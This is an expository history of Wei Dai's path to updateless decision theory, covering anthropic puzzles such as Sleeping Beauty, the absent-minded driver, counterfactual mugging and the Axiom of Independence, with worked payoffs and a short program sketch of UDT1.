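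Mallah also thought that any reasonable goal must depend on the measure of conscious thoughts, such as the number of thoughts happier than "life sucks". To evaluate the goal, you would first have to find the conscious thoughts in a mathematical model of the world and measure them. Dai replied that you can care about any property of the whole structure of computation. You might make no distinction between conscious and unconscious computations, or you might care less about conscious thoughts in a simulated world than about those in your own. Neither goal is ill-defined or self-defeating. So the procedure doesn't itself need a theory of consciousness, although someone whose goal is the welfare of conscious beings still needs one.

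Mallah also worried about the oracle itself. If its simulations were too perfect, they would contain conscious beings, so someone asking whether to buy one can of vegetables or two might create a peculiar multiverse. Dai said that he had never meant the oracle as a realistic example, and that its builders could tell it to disregard such beings, a value judgement that nobody could refute on objective grounds.

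Mallah did grant Dai one distinction. We use decision theory to get what we want and anthropic reasoning to find something out, and we need not take the same thoughts into account in both. Suppose that choosing A would make you more likely to think about anthropic reasoning later. If the reference class contains only thoughts that use anthropic reasoning, this affects your estimate of how likely you are to choose A, but it gives you no reason to choose A unless you enjoy such thoughts.

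Dai rejected even this much independence. Without a decision theory, he wrote, there is no constraint on how you reason about your place in the world: "You might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions." He had reached this view in March 1998, and now he had a procedure to go with it. The view is too strong as a general claim about belief, because consistency also constrains what you can believe. In 1997 he had derived 2/3 for heads on waking from 1/2 for the original, using the rules of probability without any bets. Dai could answer that Dutch book arguments justify those rules, but the bets of 1997 had shown that such arguments are weaker when the bettor may be copied.

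The dispute over measure continued in December 2001 in the thread *relevance of the real measure*. Finney imagined someone who cares only about what happens if an unlikely outcome B occurs, and who bets everything on B. He allowed that this is rational in a sense, but said it will turn out badly in practice because the person is likely to experience the other outcome. He concluded that you can't set measure however you like. On Dai's later view that the weights express how much you care about outcomes, this gambler makes no mistake by his own standards.

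### When the copies' choices interact

In June 2002 Finney asked whether it is better to run a very pleasant experience twice, or to run it once and a slightly less pleasant one once. Dai thought the answer depends on your preferences, and he soon saw a conflict with SSA. Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, described an experiment with four copies, A1, A2, B1 and B2, who must guess the millionth binary digit of pi. The experimenter shows A1 and A2 the correct digit and shows B1 and B2 the wrong one, and no copy knows which he is. A copy who guesses correctly gets a very pleasant experience, or a slightly less pleasant one if he is A2. The experimenter halts any copy who guesses wrong.

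If they all guess the digit they see, A1 and A2 are right, and they get one very pleasant experience and one slightly less pleasant. If they all guess the opposite, B1 and B2 are right, and they get two very pleasant experiences of the same kind. Under SSA, each copy has a 1/4 chance of being any one of the four. Guessing the opposite gives him a 1/2 chance of the better experience, while guessing what he sees gives him a 1/4 chance of each, so he should guess the opposite. But someone who values variety among his copies' experiences would want them all to guess what they see. Dai proposed that each copy should consider himself to be all four "simultaneously" and compare the two pairs of experiences, as the oracle would.

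Finney and Russell Standish, another member of the list, doubted that variety could matter between copies who never meet. Finney argued that you tire of apples by the twentieth, but if twenty of you in separate universes each eat one fruit, and apples are your favourite, then an apple is the best choice for each of you. Dai's best reply was to replace the experiences with prizes that the copies win for their original. You may prefer a television to a stereo and still prefer one of each to two televisions. The original owns both prizes, so their values don't simply add up.

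Thirteen days after his first post, Dai withdrew his claim against SSA. Dai (2002) explained that he had forgotten game theory. Two copies whose choices interact are two players, even if they began as one person and want the same things. In his simplified example, copies A and B each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If A chooses option 1, the original person wins a good television, and if A chooses option 2, he wins a worse one. If B chooses option 1, the original wins a stereo, and if B chooses option 2, he wins a good television. The original prefers either television to the stereo, but he prefers a good television and a stereo to two televisions.

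If you look only at the prize that you will win yourself, option 2 seems better, since it gives you an even chance of either television. To take the other copy into account, suppose that the pairs of prizes have these utilities:

| Prizes the original ends up with | Utility | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Good television and stereo | 10 | Both choose 1 |
| Two good televisions | 7 | A chooses 1, B chooses 2 |
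| Worse television and good television | 6 | Both choose 2 |
| Worse television and stereo | 4 | A chooses 2, B chooses 1 |

If you expect the other copy to choose option 1, choosing it too gives 10. Switching to option 2 gives 4 if you are A and 7 if you are B, an average of 5.5. Both choosing option 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. SSA supplied the even odds of being A or B, and it no longer leads to a bad result. (Dai's message twice names option 2 where his argument needs option 1.)

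With these numbers, though, it is also an equilibrium for both copies to choose option 2. This gives 6, and a copy who switches alone again expects 5.5. Dai suggested that the copies could coordinate on the better equilibrium, either beforehand or implicitly. The oracle's method does not require coordination, because it compares 10 with 6 directly.

Dai also preferred game theory because of a case he called the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners get a year each if both cooperate and five years each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. Each has forgotten which prisoner he is. If you consider yourself to be both prisoners, you will cooperate, which Dai thought contradicts our intuition. Cooperation is not an equilibrium, because if you expect the other to cooperate, you can cut your own sentence from a year to three months by defecting,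 whichever prisoner you are.

This is a real objection if the two prisoners might choose differently. If amnesia leaves them so alike that they are certain to choose the same way, both will serve one year or both will serve five, so even a selfish prisoner should want both to cooperate. Dai ruled out different choices in his 2007 die example by making the simulations identical and deterministic. In 2002 he had given up the idea of considering oneself to be several people at once, at least for players with different preferences.

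By August he had built the equilibrium idea into a more general scheme, which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists as "a framework for multiverse decision theory". It drew on a paper that Dai (2002) had recommended to the list in April, in *decision theory papers*. The paper, by the economist Barton Lipman, is about agents who don't know all the logical consequences of what they know. Dai needed such agents because an agent who knew every logical truth about a multiverse of all consistent universes would already know what it was going to do.

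In the framework, you assume that every observer-moment you might be follows a certain strategy, and you check whether you could expect to do better by being the only one to depart from it. To calculate expected utility, you multiply, for each possibility, the probability that a description of the multiverse is true, the probability that you are at a given position in it, the probability that your act has certain consequences, and the utility of the result to someone in that position. Then you add up the products. The theory can now account for selfish people, since utility can differ between positions, but it again requires the probability of being a particular observer, which the oracle did not need. Dai noticed that you could raise this probability and lower the matching utility without changing any choice, so he thought that nobody could settle one without the other.

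Two days later he started a thread called "SIA and the presumptuous philosopher". The title refers to Bostrom's example of a philosopher who uses SIA to favour the theory with more observers before physicists have tested it. He returned to this example in September 2009, after proposing UDT.

### What the oracle still lacked

The 2001 proposal already contains an important part of the updateless approach. The oracle judges its answer by the consequences in all the worlds, including those that an ordinary reasoner with the same evidence would discard. Suppose it faces counterfactual mugging and the coin has landed tails. If the predictor in the heads world runs the oracle's program to see whether it would pay, that run is one of the oracle's instances. The oracle then counts the large reward on heads as a consequence of paying, so it pays.

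But Dai didn't explain how to work out what would happen if all the instances gave a certain answer. A full simulation of the worlds would include the oracle simulating them, so it would have to contain the answer the oracle was still trying to choose. Mallah remarked that no system can exactly model a system that contains itself, and was glad that Dai had asked only for approximate consequences. But even an approximation has to assume something about what the oracle does, and if the oracle is deterministic, all but one of the possible assumptions are false. Dai had raised this difficulty in 1998, when he could no longer say what the effects of a choice were. He returned to it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where he put the reader in the place of a decision algorithm that knows its own source code and has to choose an output.

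The proposal also has no rule for imperfect copies. In 1997 Dai had asked Yudkowsky what to believe about a clone that is 1% or 10% defective, and the oracle would have to determine whether such a clone counts as an instance of itself. Copies with different information are another problem. An experimenter might number two copies 1 and 2, tell each his number, and pay them only if they choose different options. Copy 1 can ask what happens if everyone who sees a 1 chooses the first option, but the answer depends on what everyone who sees a 2 will do, and the oracle takes one question at a time.

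## Sleeping Beauty, the absent-minded driver and plans that beliefs overturn

Amnesia can put one person in much the same position as the oracle's many instances. Someone who will face the same choice twice, and won't remember the first time, can't decide to answer differently each time. She can work out beforehand which answer would be best if she always gave it. But when she has to choose, she also has beliefs about which occasion this is, and given those beliefs, a different answer can seem better.

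### Tickets for Sleeping Beauty

Suppose that each time the researchers wake Beauty, once on heads and twice on tails, they offer her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she considers a policy of always buying the ticket for c dollars. On heads she buys one worthless ticket and loses c. On tails she buys two winning tickets and gains 2(1 − c). Her average gain is ½ × (−c) + ½ × 2(1 − c), or 1 − 1.5c, so the policy is worth adopting at any price below 2/3 of a dollar.

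Now suppose that on tails the researchers cancel Tuesday's ticket and refund her money, so only one purchase counts. The average gain is then ½ × (−c) + ½ × (1 − c), or ½ − c, and the policy is worth adopting only if c is below 1/2. Beauty can find both prices if she knows that the coin is fair and how many purchases count, without deciding what her credence will be when she wakes.

The prices match the thirder's credence in tails (2/3) and the halfer's (1/2), so a Beauty who just multiplies her waking credence by the prize will get one of the two cases wrong. If tickets cost 60 cents, always buying gains 10 cents on average under the original terms, but a halfer who values each ticket at 50 cents refuses. If only one purchase counts, always buying loses 10 cents on average, but a thirder who values the ticket at 67 cents buys it. These mistakes don't refute either credence, because the thirder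 could correct hers by allowing for the chance that today's ticket won't count, and the halfer could correct hers by allowing for the second purchase.

A ticket can also have one value before the experiment and another during it. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a man in a car he doesn't control. The road has two junctions that he can't tell apart, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. At each junction the car leaves the road with probability 1/2. Someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both junctions. At the start, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so the ticket is worth $25 and he refuses. At a junction, he thinks he is twice as likely to be at the first as at the second, so the chance becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The ticket is now worth $33.33 and he buys it, although he knew from the start that he would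 reach a junction.

This only looks like a change of mind. If he always buys at junctions, he loses $30 on one ticket half the time, loses $60 on two tickets a quarter of the time, and gains $140 on two tickets a quarter of the time. His average gain is $5, so even at the start he should plan to buy at the junctions and only there. Similarly, a single ticket sold on Sunday is worth 50 cents to Beauty, while tickets sold at every waking are worth 67 cents each.

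### The drive home

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe an absent-minded driver. He is sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he will have to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. He knows that at an exit he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has passed another.

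If he can't use a coin or any other random device, he has only two plans. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so he plans to continue. When he then reaches a junction, he reasons that his plan takes him through both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting would give an average of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 he gets by continuing. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he can't have got past the first junction, so this must be the first and he should continue, which starts the same reasoning again.

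Dynamic inconsistency usually arises because tastes change or news arrives between the plan and the act. Piccione and Rubinstein stressed that neither happens here. The driver wants the same things throughout, and he was already certain in the bar that he would reach a junction.

A coin helps him, because getting home requires him to continue at one junction and exit at the other. If he tosses a fair coin at each, he gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25. In general, if he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

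4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Randomising helps the driver only because he may face the same choice twice on one drive without remembering the first time. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, without this kind of forgetting, some plan with no randomness always does at least as well as any random one. If each choice can come up only once, the average payoff from randomising there is a weighted average of the options' payoffs, so always taking the best option is at least as good. The driver's average payoff contains the product p(1 − p), which is zero if he always does the same thing.

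### Second thoughts at the junction

Suppose he sets out with the plan of continuing with probability 2/3. He reaches the first junction on every drive and the second on two drives out of three. When he finds himself at a junction, he therefore gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 2/3), or 3/5, to its being the first. Suppose also that he takes whatever he decides now to settle what he will do at any later junction. If he is at the first, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. The average is

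3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is greatest at p = 1/3. By this calculation, his plan is worth 1.6 and the new choice is worth 1.8. But a driver who uses 1/3 at both junctions gets only 1 per drive, less than the 4/3 he planned for.

The driver would revise this new choice too. If he continues with probability 1/3, he reaches the second junction less often, so he should assign probability 3/4 to being at the first. He then prefers to continue with probability 1/2. The next revision gives 5/12, and the revisions converge to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein found that this is the only plan the driver would not want to revise at a junction.

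His mistake is to treat the 2/5 chance that he has passed the first junction as fixed, whatever p he is considering. If he is at the second junction, he has already chosen in the same way at the first, where a lower p would more often have sent him into the disastrous area.

The driver could let his belief vary with p by setting the probability of being at the first junction to 1/(1 + p). A commenter on a post that Dai later wrote about the driver did this and got an average payoff of (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is greatest at about p = 0.53. The commenter pointed out that this counts the payoff twice for a drive that reaches both junctions. Since every drive that pays anything reaches both junctions, the double counting alone would only double the average. The answer moves away from 2/3 because dividing by 1 + p, the average number of junctions per drive, gives an average per junction, while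 the driver is paid per drive. In 1997 Finney had found a similar gap between averaging over runs of the copying experiment and averaging over the people in them.

| How the driver chooses | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per drive |
|---|---|---|
| He follows the plan from the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| He revises it once at a junction and uses the result at both | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| He keeps revising until he has no reason to | 4/9 | 1.19 |
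| He maximises the average per junction | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The belief of 3/5 is open to dispute for the same reason that Beauty's credence is. Another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one decision point on one side of a coin toss and two indistinguishable ones on the other. Counting visits gives each point 1/3, as thirders do. Piccione and Rubinstein also thought it reasonable to divide the probability of each whole history among the points in it, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as halfers do. They noted that someone with the second set of beliefs would accept a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-point side and loses $1 on the other. If he gets the offer at every point, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time. The driver also abandons his plan if he counts as halfers do. He then has a 2/3 chance of being at the first junction and prefers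 to continue with probability 5/12.

### One junction at a time

Piccione and Rubinstein called the example a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. They rejected the assumption that a choice at one intersection settles the choice at the other. They wrote that the driver at an intersection "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection" (quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*). He should therefore take his behaviour at the other intersection as given and ask what is best at this one.

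Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction, and assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he exits now, his expected payoff is 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first junction takes him to the second, where he gets 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 on average. Continuing from the second takes him to the motel, which is worth 1. His expected payoff from continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. Since both acts are equally good, he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same calculation in their first paper, after discussions with Aumann and the economist Roger Myerson, and had proved that the best plan always passes this test.

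The reply depends on the thirder's way of counting. If the driver instead assigns a 2/3 chance to being at the first junction, exiting gives 4/3 and continuing gives 5/3, so he would continue every time and abandon the plan. The reply also gives him no reason to continue with probability 2/3, since any other probability would look equally good to him at the junction. And if he can't randomise, no choice passes the test, because a driver who expects to continue at the other junction prefers to exit, and one who expects to exit there prefers to continue. In the bar, his best plan is still to continue.

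A worse choice can also pass the test. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, in the same journal issue, observed that the driver values the drive at 4/3 in the bar and at more than that once he reaches a junction, which is 1.6 with the numbers above. Suppose that someone at each junction offers him 1.5 to give up the drive and stop there. If he expects to refuse at the other junction, refusing here looks better, because 1.6 is more than 1.5, so always refusing passes the test. But a driver who always refuses gets 4/3 on average, while one who always accepts stops at the first junction with 1.5. Always accepting passes the test too, so the driver can't use the test to choose between them. Dai had met this difficulty in 2002 in the game with the televisions and the stereo, where his copies could settle on the worse of two equilibria.

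The article *absentminded driver* on Arbital, a site that explains technical subjects, gives 2/3 as the right answer. It adds that causal decision theories reach this answer only by a complicated route and that some versions never reach it.

Aumann and his colleagues thought it would take wizardry for a choice at one junction to control the choice at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein, conversely, asked what "mysterious psychic process" could convince a man that his present choice is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They found some appeal in both assumptions but thought neither was always right.

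The oracle's method supports them on this point. It assumes that every instance gives the same answer, which is the assumption Aumann and his colleagues blamed, but it still gives 2/3 because it compares whole drives and does not depend on which junction the driver is at. The assumption causes trouble only when the driver combines it with a fixed belief about where he is.

### Dai on the dispute

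Dai (2009) brought the problem to LessWrong on 16 September 2009, about five weeks after he had proposed UDT, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. He asked why Aumann and his colleagues had devised their test when the driver could simply remember the plan, or work it out again at each junction, and follow it. Dai wrote that UDT amounts to doing this in problems like this one. If random devices are allowed, the agent exits on one third of the random inputs it might receive.

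Dai offered several guesses about the economists' reasons. The simple solution might be too obvious to publish, and it ignores the probability of being at the first junction, which seems as though it should matter. They may have wanted a rule that human beings could accept, or leaned towards a game-like answer because Aumann was a game theorist. They may not have been thinking of an AI that can modify itself to use any decision theory. They may also have been considering a single case of inconsistency without the other known cases, whereas Dai had spent years on copying puzzles before he came to the driver.

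The economists' views were closer to his than the post suggests. Aumann and colleagues wrote that "one should do what one planned to do", and Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They disagreed about whether a driver who reconsiders at the junction, using his beliefs there, will reach the same answer.

Piccione and Rubinstein had imagined a driver who can replace his own decision procedure. He runs a program that computes the rational strategy, and at each junction he chooses whether to execute its output or to erase the program and install one that continues with some other fixed probability. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. If he believes that he would have kept the original at any earlier junction, he should now replace it, since he values keeping it at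 1.6 and replacing it at 1.8. But if he always replaces it, he does so at the first junction and gets an average of 1 instead of 4/3. Being able to modify himself doesn't help him if he still decides whether to do so by his belief at the junction. To avoid this loss, he has to compare always keeping the program with always replacing it.

In the comments, Dai was less satisfied with his own theory than he had been in the post. Several readers thought they had solved the problem by finding the error in the 4/9 calculation. Dai answered that the harder task was to find a general procedure that makes the right decisions and also makes sense as an account of belief. UDT makes the right decision here, he wrote, but it never computes the probability of being at the first junction, "so epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying". A driver may reasonably want to know that probability even if he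 shouldn't base his decision on it.

There is little evidence that the absent-minded driver helped lead Dai to UDT. In April 2002 he started a thread called "decision theory papers", where he recommended Barton Lipman's paper on agents who don't know every logical truth. The other paper in his message was by the physicist David Deutsch, on probability in quantum theory, and Dai's reply eight days later is about Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Neither message mentions the driver, though Lipman also took part in the journal's debate about it. In *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, the first thread Dai started with the driver in its title is from September 2009. He may have known the problem earlier, but the dated posts support treating it as an argument for UDT more than as part of the theory's origin.

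### Which axiom fails

Two months later, on 16 November 2009, Dai discussed the axioms behind updating in a LessWrong post, "Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?" The post introduced readers to "Revisiting Savage in a Conditional World", a paper by the economist Paolo Ghirardato. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, and Ghirardato extended this result to decisions made over time. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Ghirardato's axioms are necessary and sufficient for an agent's preferences to fit expected utility maximisation with Bayesian updating. Dai pointed out that counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver violate one of these axioms, and he took this as a reason to use something like UDT instead.

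If the axioms are equivalent to updating, anyone who defends updating in these problems must defend every axiom there, including the one that the best plan violates. An opponent must explain why an axiom should be rejected here when it seems harmless in ordinary decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella after checking a barometer.

Counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver challenge updating in different ways. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who updates on tails rules out heads, and with it the reason to pay. The driver can't rule out any drive by arriving at a junction, because every drive reaches one. His difficulty is in defining the possibilities to which he would assign probabilities. Piccione and Rubinstein noted that a state in Savage's theory must not depend on what the agent does, whereas being at the second junction depends on what the driver did at the first.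 A commenter on Dai's post went further and denied that "I am at the first junction and not the second" is an event that can have a probability, since on some drives the driver reaches both.

In a postscript, Dai observed that an agent can act exactly like an updater without raising any probability. It uses the joint probability of each possibility and the evidence, and skips the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the umbrella example, after the barometer reads high, rain has a joint probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and dry weather 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.06 × −5 = −0.3 and taking it scores 0.62 × −1 = −0.62, so the agent leaves it, as it would after an ordinary update. Dai asked why human beliefs don't work like this, with probabilities that only shrink as evidence comes in. The agent still isn't updateless, because it ignores what would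 have happened if it had seen different evidence, such as a low barometer reading. It would therefore still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

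## Wei Dai's decision theory of August 2009

Two months before he proposed UDT, Dai questioned the Axiom of Independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, posted to LessWrong on 7 June 2009, Dai (2009) wrote that the axiom doesn't seem to make sense when you are uncertain about where or when you are. He had searched for earlier discussion of the problem and found none.

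### Two copies and three buttons

Under the axiom of independence, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, for any outcomes A, B and C and any probability p. If you would rather win an apple than a pear, you should also prefer a gamble that gives you an apple on heads to one that gives you a pear on heads, as long as both give the same prize on tails. Only one side of the coin will come up, so the prize on tails shouldn't affect which fruit you want on heads. Independence is why you can work out the utility of an act in each possible world separately and then take the average.

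The case is different for two places in the same world, because both exist and what happens in one can affect the other. In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press C.

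Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and you have no idea which. If you both press A, or both press B, there is an even chance that neither of you is protected. If you both press C, one of you is certain to be protected. But your own chance of protection is 1/2 whichever button you press, so you can't see the advantage of C by considering only what happens to you.

In the comments, Dai showed how this conflicts with the axiom. Let A mean "I get vaccine A", let B mean "I get vaccine B", and let p be the probability that I am the original. The axiom implies that

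pA + (1 − p)A is better than pB + (1 − p)A if and only if pA + (1 − p)B is better than pB + (1 − p)B.

The right-hand side is true, because one dose of each vaccine is better than two doses of B. The left-hand side is false, because two doses of A are worse than one of each. "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because its value depends on what the other copy gets.

You could instead describe the outcomes for the whole world, such as "we both get vaccine A". But then the outcome of pressing a button is the same whichever copy you are, so the probability of being the original plays no part in the decision. Dai concluded that such probabilities would have to get their meaning from an extended decision theory. He wrote that until someone supplied one, it was not completely clear what people were arguing about when they argued about Sleeping Beauty.

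Places can also interact physically. A commenter imagined a player who enters a room twice, with her memory erased in between, and presses one of two buttons each time. Button X pays $100 with probability p. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but only if it has not paid already. Always pressing X earns 2p × $100 on average, and always pressing Y earns (2p − p²) × $150, so Y is better only if p is below 2/3. The player can't calculate what one press of Y is worth without knowing what she does on the other visit.

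Another commenter turned the vaccine example into a game between two people in numbered rooms, who win $100 each if they choose different numbers, and asked what was so interesting about it. Dai replied that the paradox disappears in this version because game theory allows for interactions between players. He had used the same approach to defend SSA in 2002. But the calculation that solves the game doesn't use the probability of being in either room, so he still wanted to know what such a probability means.

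The vaccine example is weaker than it looks as an argument against independence. If you expect the other copy to press the same button as you, C gives you an even chance of "I get A and he gets B" or "I get B and he gets A". This is not a mixture of "we both get A" and "we both get B", so you can prefer it to either without breaking the axiom. The conflict arises only if you describe C as an even chance of A or B for yourself, as a causal decision theorist would. Dai accepted this in 2024 and thought the example was a better argument against causal decision theory than against independence, though the argument from physical interaction might still hold.

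Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong member, replied to the original post, saying that independence is only an approximation for *any* kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can take account of each other. He recommended choosing a whole strategy at once, with the constraint that you act the same way in situations you can't tell apart. Dai asked whether probabilities had any role in Nesov's decision theory.

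### A mugging and an unpublished theory

Nesov's view came from counterfactual mugging, the puzzle in which a predictor asks you for money after a coin lands tails. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted in March 2009, Nesov called the predictor Omega and set the stakes at $100 on tails and $10,000 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying only loses you $100. Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay by stipulating that you had no chance to commit beforehand, that you will never meet Omega again, and that the coin lands the same way in nearly every quantum branch. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from that July, said the puzzle had caused a bigger stir than anything else the post's author had seen on the site.

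Yudkowsky had been saving his own theory for a PhD thesis or some other publication. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) summarised it six days after Dai proposed UDT, and *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gave a full account. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), you choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out, wherever it is carried out. Yudkowsky compared this to two calculators, on Mars and Venus, that both multiply 123 by 456. If you see 56,088 on the Mars calculator, you know what the Venus one shows, although neither affects the other. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave another containing $1,000. A TDT agent leaves the $1,000, because it treats its choice and the prediction as results of the same computation. But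 it still updates on what it observes, and Yudkowsky said in August 2009 that he did not know how to handle counterfactual mugging.

### Choosing an output

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on 13 August 2009, Dai combined ideas from these discussions with some of his own. Yudkowsky was calling the result "updateless" within a week, and people now call this version UDT1 to distinguish it from later ones.

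The agent is a program, S. Its input, X, is a string of bits that records all its memories and sensory data, and it must return another string, Y. Dai asked what the consequences would be if S returned Y instead of some other string, Z. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and may then run differently. Dai called such effects computational consequences.

Choosing an output for S also has logical consequences for programs that never call S. If another program always gives the same output as S, choosing S's output settles what that program returns. The connection can also be partial, as with a program that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees with S only on some inputs. This helps with a question Dai had put to Yudkowsky in 1997, about clones that are 1% or 10% defective. The agent only needs to estimate how such a clone's behaviour depends on the output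 of S, not decide whether the clone counts as itself.

Dai treated the physical universe as another program, with S embedded in it. An agent that doesn't know which universe it is in has a list of these world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each has an execution history, the full record of what happens when it runs. The agent has a utility function U that assigns a value to every list of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, with one history for each program. If what the agent wants in one universe doesn't depend on what happens in the others, U reduces to a separate utility for each history, multiplied by a weight for its program that acts as a prior probability.

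The agent then chooses as follows:

1. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the lists of histories, on the assumption that S returns Y when its input is X.
2. It calculates the expected utility of Y, which is the sum of P_Y(E) × U(E) over all the lists E.
3. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

The history of a fully specified program is a mathematical fact, so P_Y expresses uncertainty about mathematics. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies these probabilities, so it doesn't have to simulate its own choice in advance, as the oracle of 2001 would have had to. The input X identifies the calls that the output will answer, and the agent does not use X as evidence to change the weights of the programs.

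Counterfactual mugging has one world program for each side of the coin. The tails program calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "pay". The heads program contains Omega's prediction of what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". (Dai's own code swaps heads and tails.) If the prediction is correct with probability q whatever S returns, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q) dollars, so the agent pays if q is above 0.505.

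The result also depends on which other predictors might exist. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is r, and both predict perfectly, paying is worth 4,950(1 − r) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000r. UDT1 therefore justifies paying only for agents whose prior puts r below about 0.33. An agent that has met Omega would normally ignore No-mega, but a UDT1 agent can't, because No-mega's payment also depends on what S would return in this situation.

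### What the theory leaves open

Dai acknowledged that he had no method for calculating P_Y, because nobody knew how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. He also acknowledged that nobody knew how to translate a person's preferences about the world into preferences about programs. He described maximising expected utility as a placeholder, since it might not be the right way to deal with mathematical uncertainty.

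One commenter doubted that the agent could recognise where a world program depends on it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Dai answered that an AI would have to use methods that sometimes give wrong answers, which was another reason it needed to handle mathematical uncertainty.

Dai and Yudkowsky also disagreed about when two decisions are logically connected. Dai imagined two people who each design an AI. The AIs then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. He thought that two AIs running TDT would cooperate, but that the designers' choices were independent, so each designer would want an AI that defects. Yudkowsky replied that the designers' decisions were not independent, because Dai himself was predicting that they would all reason the same way and choose defection.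 This objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how strong the connection is. Dai wondered whether anyone could make sense of such cases without a formal theory of logical correlation.

### Sleeping Beauty as a program

Dai's post doesn't include a program for Sleeping Beauty, but his notation makes one easy to write. Suppose, as before, that each time she wakes she can pay c dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails.

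```
def P(coin):
    money = 0
    if coin == "heads":
        if S("awake") == "buy": money = money - c        # Monday
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("awake") == "buy": money = money + 1 - c    # Monday
        if S("awake") == "buy": money = money + 1 - c    # Tuesday
    return money
```

The two world programs, P("heads") and P("tails"), each have a weight of 1/2. All three calls to S have the same input, so they return the same output. S therefore compares the same two policies that Beauty compared on Sunday, and it buys at any price below 2/3 of a dollar without estimating what day it is or how the coin landed.

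Now suppose the researchers tell her the day, so S receives "Monday" or "Tuesday" instead of "awake". Each program calls S once with "Monday", so buying on Monday is worth ½ × (−c) + ½ × (1 − c), and she should pay up to $0.50. Only the tails program calls S with "Tuesday", so on Tuesday she should pay up to $1. The three prices match a thirder's credences in tails on waking, on learning that it is Monday, and on learning that it is Tuesday.

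UDT1 does not prove the thirders right. If Beauty values her average winnings per waking instead of her total winnings, Monday's gain on tails counts for only half as much. Buying on Monday is then worth ½ × (−c) + ½ × ½ × (1 − c), so she should pay at most 1/3.

| Input to S | Highest price if she values total winnings | Highest price if she values average winnings per waking |
|---|---|---|
| "awake" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
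| "Monday" | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| "Tuesday" | 1 | 1 |

The prices in the last column match the credences that a halfer like David Lewis has in tails. Such a halfer raises his credence in heads to 2/3 when he learns that it is Monday. The two columns use the same weights for the coin and differ only in the utility function. A UDT1 agent can therefore bet like a halfer or a thirder, and the theory does not determine which utility function Beauty should have.

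### How learning survives

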